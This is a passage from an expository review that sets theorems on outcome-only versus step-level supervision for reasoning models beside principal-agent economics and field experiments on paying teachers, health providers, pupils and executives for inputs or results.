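However, the theorem's stated bounds do not establish the claimed factor of $n/\ln n$. With $m$ training examples and a constant $d$ for the complexity of the task, the error is at most $dn\ln(m/n)/m$ with step labels and at least $dn\ln(m)/m$ with outcome labels. The ratio of these bounds is only $\ln(m)/\ln(m/n)$, which is about 1.35 for 20 steps and 100,000 examples. The bound for outcome labels would have to be much higher to give the claimed factor.

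Guo's experiment is more informative than the proof. On MATH problems, whose solutions averaged 14.3 steps, learning from outcomes took 4.8 times as many labelled solutions to reach the same accuracy as learning from step labels. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. But a solution can need 14 step labels instead of one outcome label, so labelling every step would take about three times as many labels in total. This may be more expensive even though it requires fewer solutions.

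Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove a cleaner result for supervised learning. Their learner tries to reproduce an unknown rule that writes text one token at a time, and is tested only on the last token. If the training data include the complete text, the number of examples needed does not depend on the text's length. If they include only the last token, the number can grow with length at almost any rate up to linear. The first case corresponds to imitating worked solutions, and the second to learning from answers alone. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the steps are visible because the policy wrote them, and only the judgments of the steps are missing.

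Emadi's result seems to conflict most directly with that of Jia and colleagues, because it claims an exponential gap. It concerns a test of whether one particular step was good or bad, using only final results. Emadi assumes that each later step blurs the difference, so that a fraction $\eta<1$ of the evidence survives. After $k$ further steps, the number of results needed is at least proportional to

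$$\frac{1}{\eta^{k}\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the good and bad versions were at the start. With $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta=0.7$, the limit is 32.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues guarantee a polynomial gap only when the coverage coefficient is fixed. Emadi states that in the setting of *The Critical Horizon* this coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Jia and colleagues' bound also allows the data requirement to grow exponentially.

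Emadi concludes that critics which barely distinguish early steps may be making the best possible use of their data. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Shan and colleagues improved a critic's judgments by letting it reason in writing before scoring. Later steps also do not always obscure the effects of earlier ones. In the trigonometry response described earlier, the policy almost never recovered from one false claim.

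Where Emadi's assumption holds, the steps that cannot be judged from outcomes also hardly affect them. In the example with $\eta=0.9$, a step 110 steps before the end can change a success rate near 50% by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Its true credit is therefore close to zero, and a policy trained for right answers loses little by getting that one step wrong, although many such losses could add up. The step still matters to a developer who wants every step to be correct, as in a proof or a medical explanation, but final answers alone provide almost no information about it.

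## Economic theory of paying for results

Employers face a similar choice between paying workers for following prescribed steps (input pay) and paying them for results (output pay). Results usually depend partly on luck, so output pay sometimes rewards bad work and punishes good work. Since about 1970, economists have developed a theory of when output pay is still worth using.

In the theory, a principal pays an agent to do something. The agent's effort benefits the principal, who cannot see it, but is a burden to the agent. Economists call this moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where a fully insured driver has less reason to drive carefully and the insurer can't watch them drive.

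### The best share of an uncertain result

The standard model is a simple case of the one in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991). The result is effort plus luck, $x=e+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $s$. The principal pays a fixed amount $\beta$ plus a share $\alpha$ of the result. Effort costs the agent $ce^2/2$, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

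The agent also dislikes risk. In this model, uncertain pay is worth its average minus $r/2$ times its variance, where $r$ measures the agent's aversion to risk. The share $\alpha$ turns luck with variance $s$ into pay with variance $\alpha^2 s$, so the contract is worth

$$\beta+\alpha e-\frac{c e^2}{2}-\frac{r}{2}\alpha^2 s$$

to the agent. The agent chooses the effort that maximizes this, which is $e=\alpha/c$. The fixed amount $\beta$ has no effect on effort. It only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best share is the one that maximizes their joint surplus:

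$$\frac{\alpha}{c}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2c}-\frac{r}{2}\alpha^2 s$$

The three terms are the average result, the cost of effort and the cost of risk. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+rcs}$$

With $r=2$ and $c=1$, the share falls quickly as luck becomes more important:

| Variance of luck | Best share | Effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
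| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

The agent's effort is $\alpha/c$ at any variance, so luck doesn't make the agent less responsive to pay. But it does make strong incentives expensive, because an agent who bears more risk will accept the job only for higher average pay. If the principal paid out the whole result when the variance is 1, effort would rise to 1, but the risk would cost as much as the result is worth on average. The joint surplus would be −0.5, so the two would do better not to work together.

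An agent who doesn't mind risk ($r=0$) should receive the whole result, however much luck affects it. The agent can pay the principal a fixed fee for the job and keep whatever comes of it. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that the principal therefore gains nothing from monitoring such an agent's actions. This arrangement works only if the measured result is what the principal wants.

Paying a constant share is an assumption, and other contracts can do better when the agent chooses effort only once. In 1987, Holmström and Milgrom showed that a constant share is best in a model where the agent works continuously and sees the results accumulate, while luck keeps adding small random changes. A constant share gives this agent the same reason to work at every moment, whatever has happened so far. Holmström and Milgrom consider the model best suited to piece rates and sales commissions over a month,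 a quarter or perhaps a year.

### Which signals to use

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, dropped the straight-line assumption and asked how the best pay depends on the result. Let $f(x,a)$ be the probability density of the result $x$ when the agent's effort is $a$, and let $f_a$ be the rate at which this density changes with effort. If $U'$ is the value to the agent of a little more money and the principal doesn't mind risk, the best pay $w(x)$ satisfies

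$$\frac{1}{U'(w(x))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. Without the last term, pay would be flat and the principal would bear all the risk. The last term raises pay for results that become more likely with effort and lowers it for results that become less likely. Pay therefore follows what a result indicates about effort, which need not match what the result is worth.

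One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the principal could see effort, the best contract would pay a flat 1/4 and the repairman would choose an effort of 1. If effort is hidden and the repairman's welfare gets the same weight, the best contract pays $(1/4+x/2)^2$ for a running time of $x$, and effort falls to 1/2.

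Suppose the machine also has a component that the repairman cannot influence. If the principal can find out which component failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when the failed component was the one outside his control. Even then, his pay should rise with the running time, because a long run shows that his own components lasted.

The informativeness principle generalizes this. An additional signal $y$ can make both parties better off if and only if it says something about effort that the result doesn't already say. It is worthless exactly when the joint density splits into two factors,

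$$f(x,y;a)=g(x,y)\,h(x,a)$$

because effort then appears only alongside $x$. Even casual supervision passes this test if what the supervisor sees depends at all on effort. The principal need not collect the signal every time, either. Checking at random, or only after bad results, also provides information and costs less.

A signal that reveals nothing about effort on its own can still be useful if it explains part of the result. Suppose a salesperson's luck has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from market conditions that the principal can measure. Subtracting the effect of the market leaves a variance of 1. With the numbers used above, the best share rises from 1/9 to 1/3, and the joint surplus rises from 1/18 to 1/6.

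The same principle implies that the principal should ignore uninformative details of the outcome. If careful driving makes accidents less likely but doesn't affect how bad they are, the size of the damage gives no evidence of the driver's care beyond the fact that an accident happened. Holmström showed that a risk-neutral insurer should then charge the driver the same amount, a deductible, after every accident.

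Whether paying for results exposes a diligent agent to risk depends on which results that agent could get. Suppose the result is effort plus luck, where luck is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and the principal wants an effort of 5. Any result below 5 proves that the agent did less. The principal can therefore offer flat pay with a severe penalty for results below 5, and a diligent agent bears no risk because their result never falls that low.

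*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* states that the principle is widely regarded as the most robust result in this literature. The paper re-examines it without Holmström's simplification, which replaces the requirement that the agent choose the best effort with the weaker condition that small changes in effort not make the agent better off. His proof also assumes that the agent has a single best choice, which he found very difficult to verify in general.

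The principle also doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, and collecting signals costs money. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb note that the gain from a more precise measure can shrink towards zero as the incentive problem becomes less severe, which could justify leaving some luck in people's pay. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (Dye and Sridharan, 2005) models an agent who must both produce a new project and report honestly when it is ready. In this model, the severity of the incentive problem helps determine whether an informative signal belongs in the contract. Holmström noted that an informative signal may not help if the principal allows only simple contracts, such as a constant share.

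### One result, many contributors

A result can have many contributors, as a response has many tokens. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied what happens when the members of a team must be paid from their joint output. In Border's notes on the model, *Moral hazard in teams*, only total output $x$ is visible, and member $i$ receives $s_i(x)$. The payments must add up to what the team produced:

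$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)=x$$

Suppose ten people each produce one unit of output per unit of effort, at a cost of half the square of that effort, and luck plays no part. Surplus is highest when each puts in an effort of 1, which gives a total output of 10, a total cost of 5 and a surplus of 5. If they split the output equally, each gets back only a tenth of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 0.1. The team then produces 1 unit at a total cost of 0.05, for a surplus of 0.95.

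A different split doesn't solve the problem. For all ten to work fully, each would have to gain a whole unit of pay from each additional unit of output. That requires ten units of pay, but there is only one to distribute. The team members free-ride on one another even though nobody is unlucky or minds risk.

Holmström's solution is a principal who does not have to pay out all of the output. In the example, the principal could pay each member 1 if output reaches 10, and otherwise pay nothing and keep the output. If the other nine work fully, the tenth has good reason to work too, because the effort costs 0.5 and earns 1. But if the others do nothing, reaching 10 alone would cost 50, so it is also stable for nobody to work. The scheme also gives the principal a reason to want the team to narrowly miss its target.

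In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) notes that Holmström's solution doesn't generally achieve the best effort when team members dislike risk. Rasmusen found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, can succeed in more cases than any other contract that pays out exactly what the team produced.

Another solution is to find signals of individual effort. Comparing members' results can provide one, but only if the members share some of their luck. If two people have independent luck, each with a variance of 1, the difference between their results has a variance of 2. In the earlier example, paying on that difference would lower the best share from 1/3 to 1/5.

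### Several tasks

All these models treat effort as a single quantity, and they do not easily explain why so many employees earn fixed wages. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from a narrow focus on pay for performance to models in which employees have several tasks and employers have tools besides pay.

Holmström and Milgrom examined the dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests measured. Both could be right, because pay for one task affects how people divide their time among all their tasks.

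Suppose a teacher has two tasks, basic skills and higher-order thinking, and the tests measure only the first. The teacher does some of both even without a bonus. Each task is worth 1 per unit of effort, and $k$ is the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other. With the cost of each task otherwise scaled to $c=1$, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate becomes

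$$\alpha=\frac{1-k}{1+rs(1-k^2)}$$

If the tasks are independent, $k=0$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With $r=2$ and $s=1$, the best bonus rate is then 1/3. It falls to 0.2 at $k=0.5$, when the tasks compete for the teacher's attention, and rises to 0.6 at $k=-0.5$, when work on one makes the other easier. As $k$ approaches 1, the tasks become interchangeable uses of the same time and the rate approaches zero.

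A fixed wage can be best even if the measure is perfectly accurate and the agent doesn't mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care. The contractor is willing to work for a certain amount of time without a bonus. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind whether that time goes to speed or care, and will follow the homeowner's instructions. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes it more profitable to spend all the time on speed, and a job done without any care is worthless.

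This result depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. Otherwise, a fixed wage would bring no care either. It also depends on the two tasks drawing on the same effort, so that time spent on one is as burdensome to the worker as time spent on the other.

An employer can change the job instead of the pay. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that one worker should do the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest, with weaker ones. The employer can also restrict competing activities, since a task becomes more attractive when the alternatives are less rewarding. Holmström and Milgrom suggest their theory could explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed salary.

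### Noise and distortion

The teacher's test score has two flaws, noise and distortion. Noise is random error, such as a low score because a student had a bad day. Distortion is a systematic gap between what the measure rewards and what the principal wants, such as when a test gives no weight to higher-order thinking. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes distortion as an angle.

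Suppose there are several independent tasks, each costing half the square of the effort spent on it. Let the vector $d$ list how much a unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal, and let $y$ list how much it raises the measure. The angle $\theta$ between these vectors satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{d\cdot y}{|d|\,|y|}$$

The angle is zero if the measure weights the tasks in the same proportions as the principal does. At 90 degrees, the measure is useless. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus under the best linear contract is

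$$\frac{|d|^2}{2}\times\cos^2\theta\times\frac{1}{1+rs/|y|^2}$$

The first factor is the best possible surplus, the second is the fraction that remains after distortion, and the third is the fraction that remains after noise.

In a simple example, two tasks are each worth 1 per unit of effort, and a noiseless measure covers only the first. Ideally the agent would put an effort of 1 into each, producing 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. The best contract pays 1 for each unit of the measured task. The agent then puts an effort of 1 into that task and none into the other, so the surplus is $1-0.5=0.5$. The vectors $d=(1,1)$ and $y=(1,0)$ are 45 degrees apart, and the squared cosine of that angle is 0.5.

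The loss arises because the contract does not reward the second task. The bonus does not draw effort away from that task, because the tasks here are independent. The loss would be just as large with an agent who didn't mind risk, unlike the loss from noise.

Averaging ten independent readings of the same measure cuts the variance of its noise to a tenth but leaves the angle at 45 degrees. A measure of the right thing can therefore be better than a precise measure of something else, even if it is noisy. With $r=2$, a measure that covers both tasks equally yields a surplus of $1/(1+s)$, which exceeds 0.5 if the variance of its noise is below 1.

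Distortion does much more harm when an agent can raise the measure without doing anything useful. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989. Suppose each unit of real work is worth 1 and raises the measure by 1, while each unit of manipulation is worth 0 and raises it by 10. Then $d=(1,0)$ and $y=(1,10)$, so $\cos^2\theta$ is 1/101. Even the best contract achieves less than 1% of the possible surplus, because the principal has to keep the bonus tiny to avoid paying for manipulation.

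The angle between $d$ and $y$ is an accurate guide only if the tasks are independent and equally hard. Otherwise, Budde argues, one should compare the efforts the measure produces with the efforts that would be best. In his example, only the first of two tasks has direct value, but work on either makes the other easier. A measure that counts both equally allows three quarters of the possible surplus, rather than the half that the angle suggests, because some work on the second task is worthwhile anyway. If the agent is sufficiently averse to risk, this distorted measure is better than an undistorted one with the same signal-to-noise ratio.

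### Paying for actions or for results

If the principal can see what the agent does and knows what the agent should do, paying the agent for actions is better than paying for results. The result then provides no further information about the agent's effort, and paying for it only exposes the agent to risk from luck the agent can't control.

The principal may see that the agent is busy without knowing whether the agent is doing the right thing. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, illustrates this with a construction company that runs projects in Canada, which it knows well, and in Armenia, which it doesn't. In Canada, headquarters makes most of the decisions, monitors the manager's work and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, it lets the manager decide and bases the manager's pay on the project's profit.

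In Prendergast's model, the agent can work on one of several tasks. Output is effort plus a number that depends on the task, and only the agent knows these numbers. The agent also slightly prefers some tasks for personal reasons. If the principal paid for effort and let the agent choose the task, the agent would choose the most pleasant one. The principal must therefore either assign a task and pay for effort, or let the agent choose and pay for output. Measuring output costs more than monitoring effort.

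Suppose the numbers for two tasks come from the same normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A task that the principal assigns averages zero, while the better of the two averages $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. If we ignore the small personal preferences, output pay is better when this gain exceeds the extra cost of measuring output. If that cost is 1, output pay is better once $\sigma$ exceeds about 1.77. With three tasks, the agent's knowledge is worth more and the threshold falls to about 1.18.

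In Prendergast's model, uncertainty about which task is best favours paying for output, whereas in the standard model, luck in the measured result reduces the share of that result that should go to the worker. Both kinds of uncertainty may be greater in Armenia than in Canada, so theory alone doesn't determine how pay should vary with risk. Prendergast proposed the alternative model because studies of actual pay had given little support to the standard prediction that more risk means weaker incentives.

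Distortion can reverse the conclusion again. If unfamiliar accounting practices make it easier to falsify a project's books in Armenia, paying for profit becomes less attractive exactly where the manager's knowledge is most valuable. Prendergast therefore expects output pay to increase with uncertainty only where good measures of output exist.

The argument for output pay also assumes that the agent knows better. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) models health providers who differ in skill. Skilled providers know how well each treatment works, and less skilled ones have mistaken beliefs about it. Under input pay, both groups do what the contract rewards, so their beliefs make no difference. Under output pay, both try to produce good health, but the less skilled choose the wrong treatments.

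For example, suppose drug A works for 70% of patients and drug B for the other 30%. A contract that pays any provider for prescribing drug A will cure 70%. Under output pay, a provider who can tell the patients apart will cure all of them, while one who wrongly believes drug B is better for everyone will cure 30%. The outcome therefore depends on the principal's knowledge under input pay and on the agent's under output pay. Mohanan and colleagues tested both kinds of contract on maternity care in rural India, where they could measure the providers' actions and the patients' health.

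## Field and laboratory evidence on paying for results

The maternity experiment by Mohanan and colleagues is the closest test of these theories. Between 2012 and 2014, they recruited private maternity providers at small facilities in rural Karnataka, in southern India. They randomly assigned the providers to input pay (38 in the final sample), output pay (53) or a control group without bonuses (44). All received the same treatment guidelines and small fees for taking part.

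### Paying for care or for health

Input pay rose with the share of recommended care that mothers and newborns received. For example, a provider earned 750 rupees (about $15) for each percentage point of recommended childbirth care above 65%. Output pay rose as four bad outcomes became rarer: severe bleeding after birth, sepsis, pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure) and the death of a newborn. A provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point by which the rate of severe bleeding fell below 35%. Either contract could pay up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15% of a specialist doctor's salary. The researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers, usually one to three weeks after the birth, rather than relying on the providers' own reports.

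In the control group, 36.5% of mothers had severe bleeding. Input pay lowered the rate by 8.4 percentage points and output pay by 7.4, each about a fifth of the control rate. Neither contract clearly changed the other three outcomes, over which providers had less influence.

Output pay worked even though luck had a large effect on each provider's bonus. The researchers interviewed about 21 mothers per provider. If a provider's true bleeding rate is 29%, roughly the average under output pay, the rate among 21 mothers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the whole improvement. Such a provider has about a one in four chance of scoring above 35% and earning nothing for reducing bleeding. This fits the standard model, in which luck raises the cost of a bonus without making it less effective.

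Output pay cost more, averaging 56,812 rupees per provider compared with 13,850 for input pay. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly compensate providers for risk. But the providers didn't negotiate their contracts, so the difference came from the formulas. The output contract paid 15,000 rupees if none of a provider's newborn patients died. At the control group's death rate of 1.2%, about three quarters of providers with 21 births would collect this bonus without changing anything. The bonus alone would then average about 11,600 rupees per provider, nearly as much as the average total under input pay. The researchers warn that the cost comparison applies only to the contracts they tested, and that a less generous output contract might have worked as well.

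It is less clear how the providers reduced bleeding. Under both contracts, clinics were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock injectable drugs against bleeding, but 93% of control clinics already had them. Under output pay, providers also removed the placenta by hand less often, which suggests fewer complications, though this result could be due to chance. Input pay did not clearly raise the overall scores for recommended care, even though the contract paid for that care. Either providers mainly changed a few procedures that matter for bleeding, or the mothers' reports were too imprecise to show the change.

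### Skilled providers and neglected tasks

In the researchers' model, skill affects patients' health only under output pay. About 59% of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. The working paper's estimates imply these changes in severe bleeding, each compared with control providers of the same skill level:

| | Basic training | Advanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Input pay | −5.2 points | −10.6 points |
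| Output pay | −0.7 points | −10.1 points |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for it is weak. Advanced training was associated with an extra reduction of 9.4 points under output pay (standard error 5.2) and 5.4 points under input pay (standard error 5.4). With so few providers, the 4-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Mohanan and colleagues presented the skill result as support for the theory in their 2019 working paper, but in the version published in 2021 they say only that highly qualified providers "may have performed better" under output pay.

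The providers' own accounts fit the theory somewhat better. Among highly trained providers, output pay raised the share who said they had tried new strategies by 36 percentage points, with no clear effect among the others. J-PAL's *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary from a research network that runs randomized trials, adds that output pay reduced bleeding only among patients whose providers were less conscientious or more emotionally stable. Only 53 providers were on output pay, so these subgroups are small and the findings need to be repeated.

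Output pay also led providers to give mothers less advice about caring for a newborn at home, a drawback that the bleeding rates don't measure. This finding held up after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Advice did not decline under input pay, which rewarded it directly.

The output contract did reward newborn survival, but about 35% of providers considered newborn death the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and providers generally attributed it to what families did at home. Only 9% thought it was the most important outcome to improve, compared with 75% for bleeding. Providers seem to have shifted their effort to the result they thought they could change. Newborn deaths did not clearly increase, but they were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a rise.

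Output pay could also lead providers to turn away risky patients. The contracts became void if a provider did this, and the researchers found no sign of it. Predicted risk of complications was higher among patients in both paid groups (52% under input pay and 55% under output pay) than in the control group (46%).

### Paying pupils for inputs

Experiments in schools test a different case, because a pupil who wants a higher mark may not know how to get one. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports experiments with about 27,000 pupils at 203 schools in three American cities. In Dallas, seven- and eight-year-olds earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short quiz on it. In New York, older pupils could earn up to $250 or $500 a year for their scores on ten tests. In Chicago, 14- and 15-year-olds earned money for their grades, from $20 for a C to $50 for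 an A. Fryer then looked at results on separate tests that earned pupils no money.

Fryer found no statistically significant effect on those tests in any of the cities. In Dallas, reading scores rose by 0.012 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.069. But among Dallas pupils who took their test in English, scores rose by 0.173. Pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, read more books than the others but scored 0.118 lower than their control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fryer suspects that reading in English interfered with the weakest pupils' schooling in Spanish. If so, the payments got these pupils to read more, as intended, but reading in English was the wrong input for them.

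These experiments are weaker evidence for paying for inputs than people sometimes suppose. Fryer concluded in the abstract of the 2010 working paper that rewards raise achievement when they are for inputs but not when they are for output. The published abstract omits that conclusion and reports an effect of zero in every city. Only one city paid for an input, and its pupils were also the youngest. The experiments could also miss effects below about 0.15 standard deviations, though much smaller effects would have justified the cost.

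One explanation for the failure of output pay is that pupils were enthusiastic about the money but did not know how to earn it, and interviews in New York support this. Researchers followed twelve pupils and asked them after each test how they could earn more on the next one. The pupils talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers, but none mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

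*Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) compared rewards for effort with rewards for results in a single experiment. In 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, pupils aged roughly nine to twelve used the same mathematics software and took the same test at the end of each unit. Some classes earned rewards for mastering the practice modules, others for their scores on the unit test, and a control group earned nothing. Hirshleifer measured learning in all the classes with a further test that carried no reward, which also removed any reason to cheat on it.

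Pupils with input pay scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than the control group. Those with output pay scored 0.24 higher, but this gain was not statistically significant in most analyses. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations cost about $0.32 per pupil with input pay and $0.60 with output pay.

Input pay had two advantages in this experiment that it would not have everywhere. The software's designers already knew which exercises taught the material on the test, so there was little risk of paying for the wrong thing. Pupils also earned rewards sooner and more often. Those who had shown a strong preference for immediate rewards before the experiment responded more to input pay than the others did, by 0.28 standard deviations. But the others still responded strongly, so faster rewards do not explain the whole effect.

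### When results are noisy

Fryer also considers whether the New York pupils ignored the bonus because they thought the tests were mostly luck. The software chose harder questions as pupils answered correctly, and some pupils complained about material they had never studied. Across the three cities, the noisier the scheme, the smaller its effect. But three schemes can be ranked in only six ways, so a match by chance would not be very surprising. Fryer also points out that even with noisy tests, studying should still pay off on average, so it is unclear why pupils did not take the risk.

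Other experiments show that people can respond to noisy rewards. Berg, Ghatak and colleagues (2012), in *Motivating Knowledge Agents*, hired women in villages across Karnataka to tell their neighbours about a public health insurance scheme. Some earned a flat fee, while others earned pay that depended on how well a random sample of eligible households did on a quiz about the scheme. The women on incentive pay could not know which households the researchers would test, or whether their neighbours would remember anything. Households in their villages still scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than those in villages without an agent, while the women on a flat fee had no measurable effect.

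The extra knowledge went to households whose social background differed from the agent's. Berg and colleagues think the agents already did their best for people like themselves, and that the bonus led them to make the same effort for others. Households that learned more were also more likely to enrol in the scheme.

The size of the bonus also seems to matter. *Performance-based incentives and community health workers’ outputs, a systematic review* covers three studies of child day-care workers in Indian slums, who earned a bonus for each malnourished child whose weight improved. A child's weight depends heavily on illness and meals at home. A bonus of 100 rupees (about $1.40) on its own had no clear effect, but one of 200 rupees reduced malnutrition by about 5 percentage points over three months in each of two studies.

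Output pay can also fail among adults who presumably know their job. *Talking About Performance or Paying for It?* describes an experiment in 224 stores of a retail chain. Some managers received a bonus that rose with their store's profit, which did not significantly increase profits. Others had regular meetings to report what they had done to raise profits, and their stores' profits rose by about 7%. Stores whose managers had both showed no gain. Surveys and meeting records suggest that the bonus changed the nature of the conversations. Luck affects profits, but the experiment does not show whether it made the bonus ineffective. The meetings were not input pay either, since managers earned nothing extra for their activities.

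### Working for the formula

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a distorted measure in Kenya, where a charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools chosen at random from 100. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. The upper-grade teachers in each school won or lost together, based on their pupils' average score on the district exams. The charity assigned a very low score to any pupil who missed an exam, so that teachers would not encourage weak pupils to drop out.

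By the second year, the program schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two thirds of this gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams. The dropout rate did not change, so these pupils would have been at school anyway. The rule meant to protect weak pupils gave teachers an easy way to raise their score without teaching pupils more.

The remaining third came from higher marks. Scores on the district exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, but scores on a separate test that did not count towards the prizes hardly changed. Most of the district questions were multiple choice, whereas pupils had to write in most answers on the separate test. Teachers were no more likely to turn up at school or set homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The gain on the formula disappeared once the program ended.

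The comparison between the two tests is only suggestive, because the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant. The changes in behaviour strengthen the case and also show why researchers should not rely on teachers' reports. Three quarters of the teachers in a survey said they had set more homework because of the program, but the amount of homework their pupils reported did not differ from that at the other schools.

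Paying teachers for output can also improve learning in subjects that the pay does not reward. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested bonuses for higher test scores at primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. After two years, pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. In the multitask model's terms, teaching the rewarded subjects seems to have helped with the others instead of competing with them. Pham, Nguyen and Springer (2021) combined 37 studies of such programs in *Teacher Merit Pay* and found a small average gain in test scores, about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

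Input pay can also draw effort away from other tasks. *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) describes a program in Houston that paid pupils, parents and teachers when pupils mastered particular mathematics objectives. Mathematics scores rose, but scores in reading, science and social studies fell. In Washington, where pupils earned money for several inputs, including attendance, behaviour and homework, scores rose in both mathematics and reading. The range of tasks that earn money may therefore matter more here than whether the payments reward inputs or outputs.

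*Media and motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2019), an early report on an experiment at a Kenyan online news company, compares writers paid a fixed sum per article with writers paid for each page view. Payment by views raised the views per article by 180%, but the writers submitted fewer articles. Each contract encouraged the output it paid for, and neither directly measured the quality of the journalism.

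### Changing the answers

Teachers can also raise scores by altering their pupils' answer sheets, the extreme case of a measure rising without any useful work. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for this in Chicago's public schools. They used the test results of pupils in grades three to seven, according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, an NBER summary of their work.

Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by combining two kinds of evidence. One was an unexpected jump in a class's scores, especially if the gain vanished the following year, since real learning tends to last. The other was a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions. Either can happen by chance or through good teaching, but the two together are much harder to explain without cheating. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers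 or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Even fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened.

Jacob and Levitt later checked the method when the Chicago school system let them choose classes to retest under closer supervision. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) reports that scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept most of those gains. This makes it unlikely that the method was just picking out lucky classes.

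Teachers sometimes alter scores for reasons other than pay. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied New York's high-school exit exams, which teachers used to mark at their own schools. Far more pupils than expected scored at or just above the pass mark. The researchers found little sign that formal incentives for teachers or schools were the cause, and concluded that teachers mostly wanted to help pupils who had narrowly failed. The manipulation disappeared after the state made marking independent, which removed the opportunity to alter scores but left pay unchanged.

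Averaging several tests reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the same teacher alters the answers every time. The retests in Chicago worked because the teachers no longer handled the answer sheets.

### Paying executives for luck

The informativeness principle implies that pay should generally filter out luck that the employer can measure. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether large American companies do this. Their measure of luck for oil companies was the world price of oil, which no single chief executive controls. For other companies, they used exchange rates or the industry's average performance.

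They first estimated how much of each company's performance these outside forces explained, then measured how the chief executive's pay responded to that part alone. Pay rose about as much for an extra dollar of profit from luck as for an extra dollar in general. The companies could have looked up the oil price and corrected for it, so difficulty measuring luck does not explain this result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan favour the explanation that many chief executives have gained influence over their own pay, and that good times make large rises easier to justify. In support, they found less pay for luck in better-governed companies, such as those with a large shareholder on the board. A more innocent explanation is that rival companies may be willing to pay more for an experienced executive when oil prices rise. Owners may also link pay to the oil price to encourage executives to notice price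 changes and respond to them.

Later studies disagree about whether bad luck lowers executives' pay as much as good luck raises it. Garvey and Milbourn (2006), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, estimated that executives lose 25% to 45% less pay from bad luck than they gain from good luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, found no such asymmetry. If the later result is right, pay for luck exposes executives to unnecessary risk but doesn't systematically protect them from bad years.

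### Judging a decision by its result

Laboratory experiments can rule out most of these explanations, because the researchers control what the evaluator knows. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had students judge decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a surgeon decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The man recovered in some versions of the story and died in others. The students had the same information about the risks in every version, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the ending. They still rated the decision better when the man survived, even though they tended to agree that the result should not affect their judgment.

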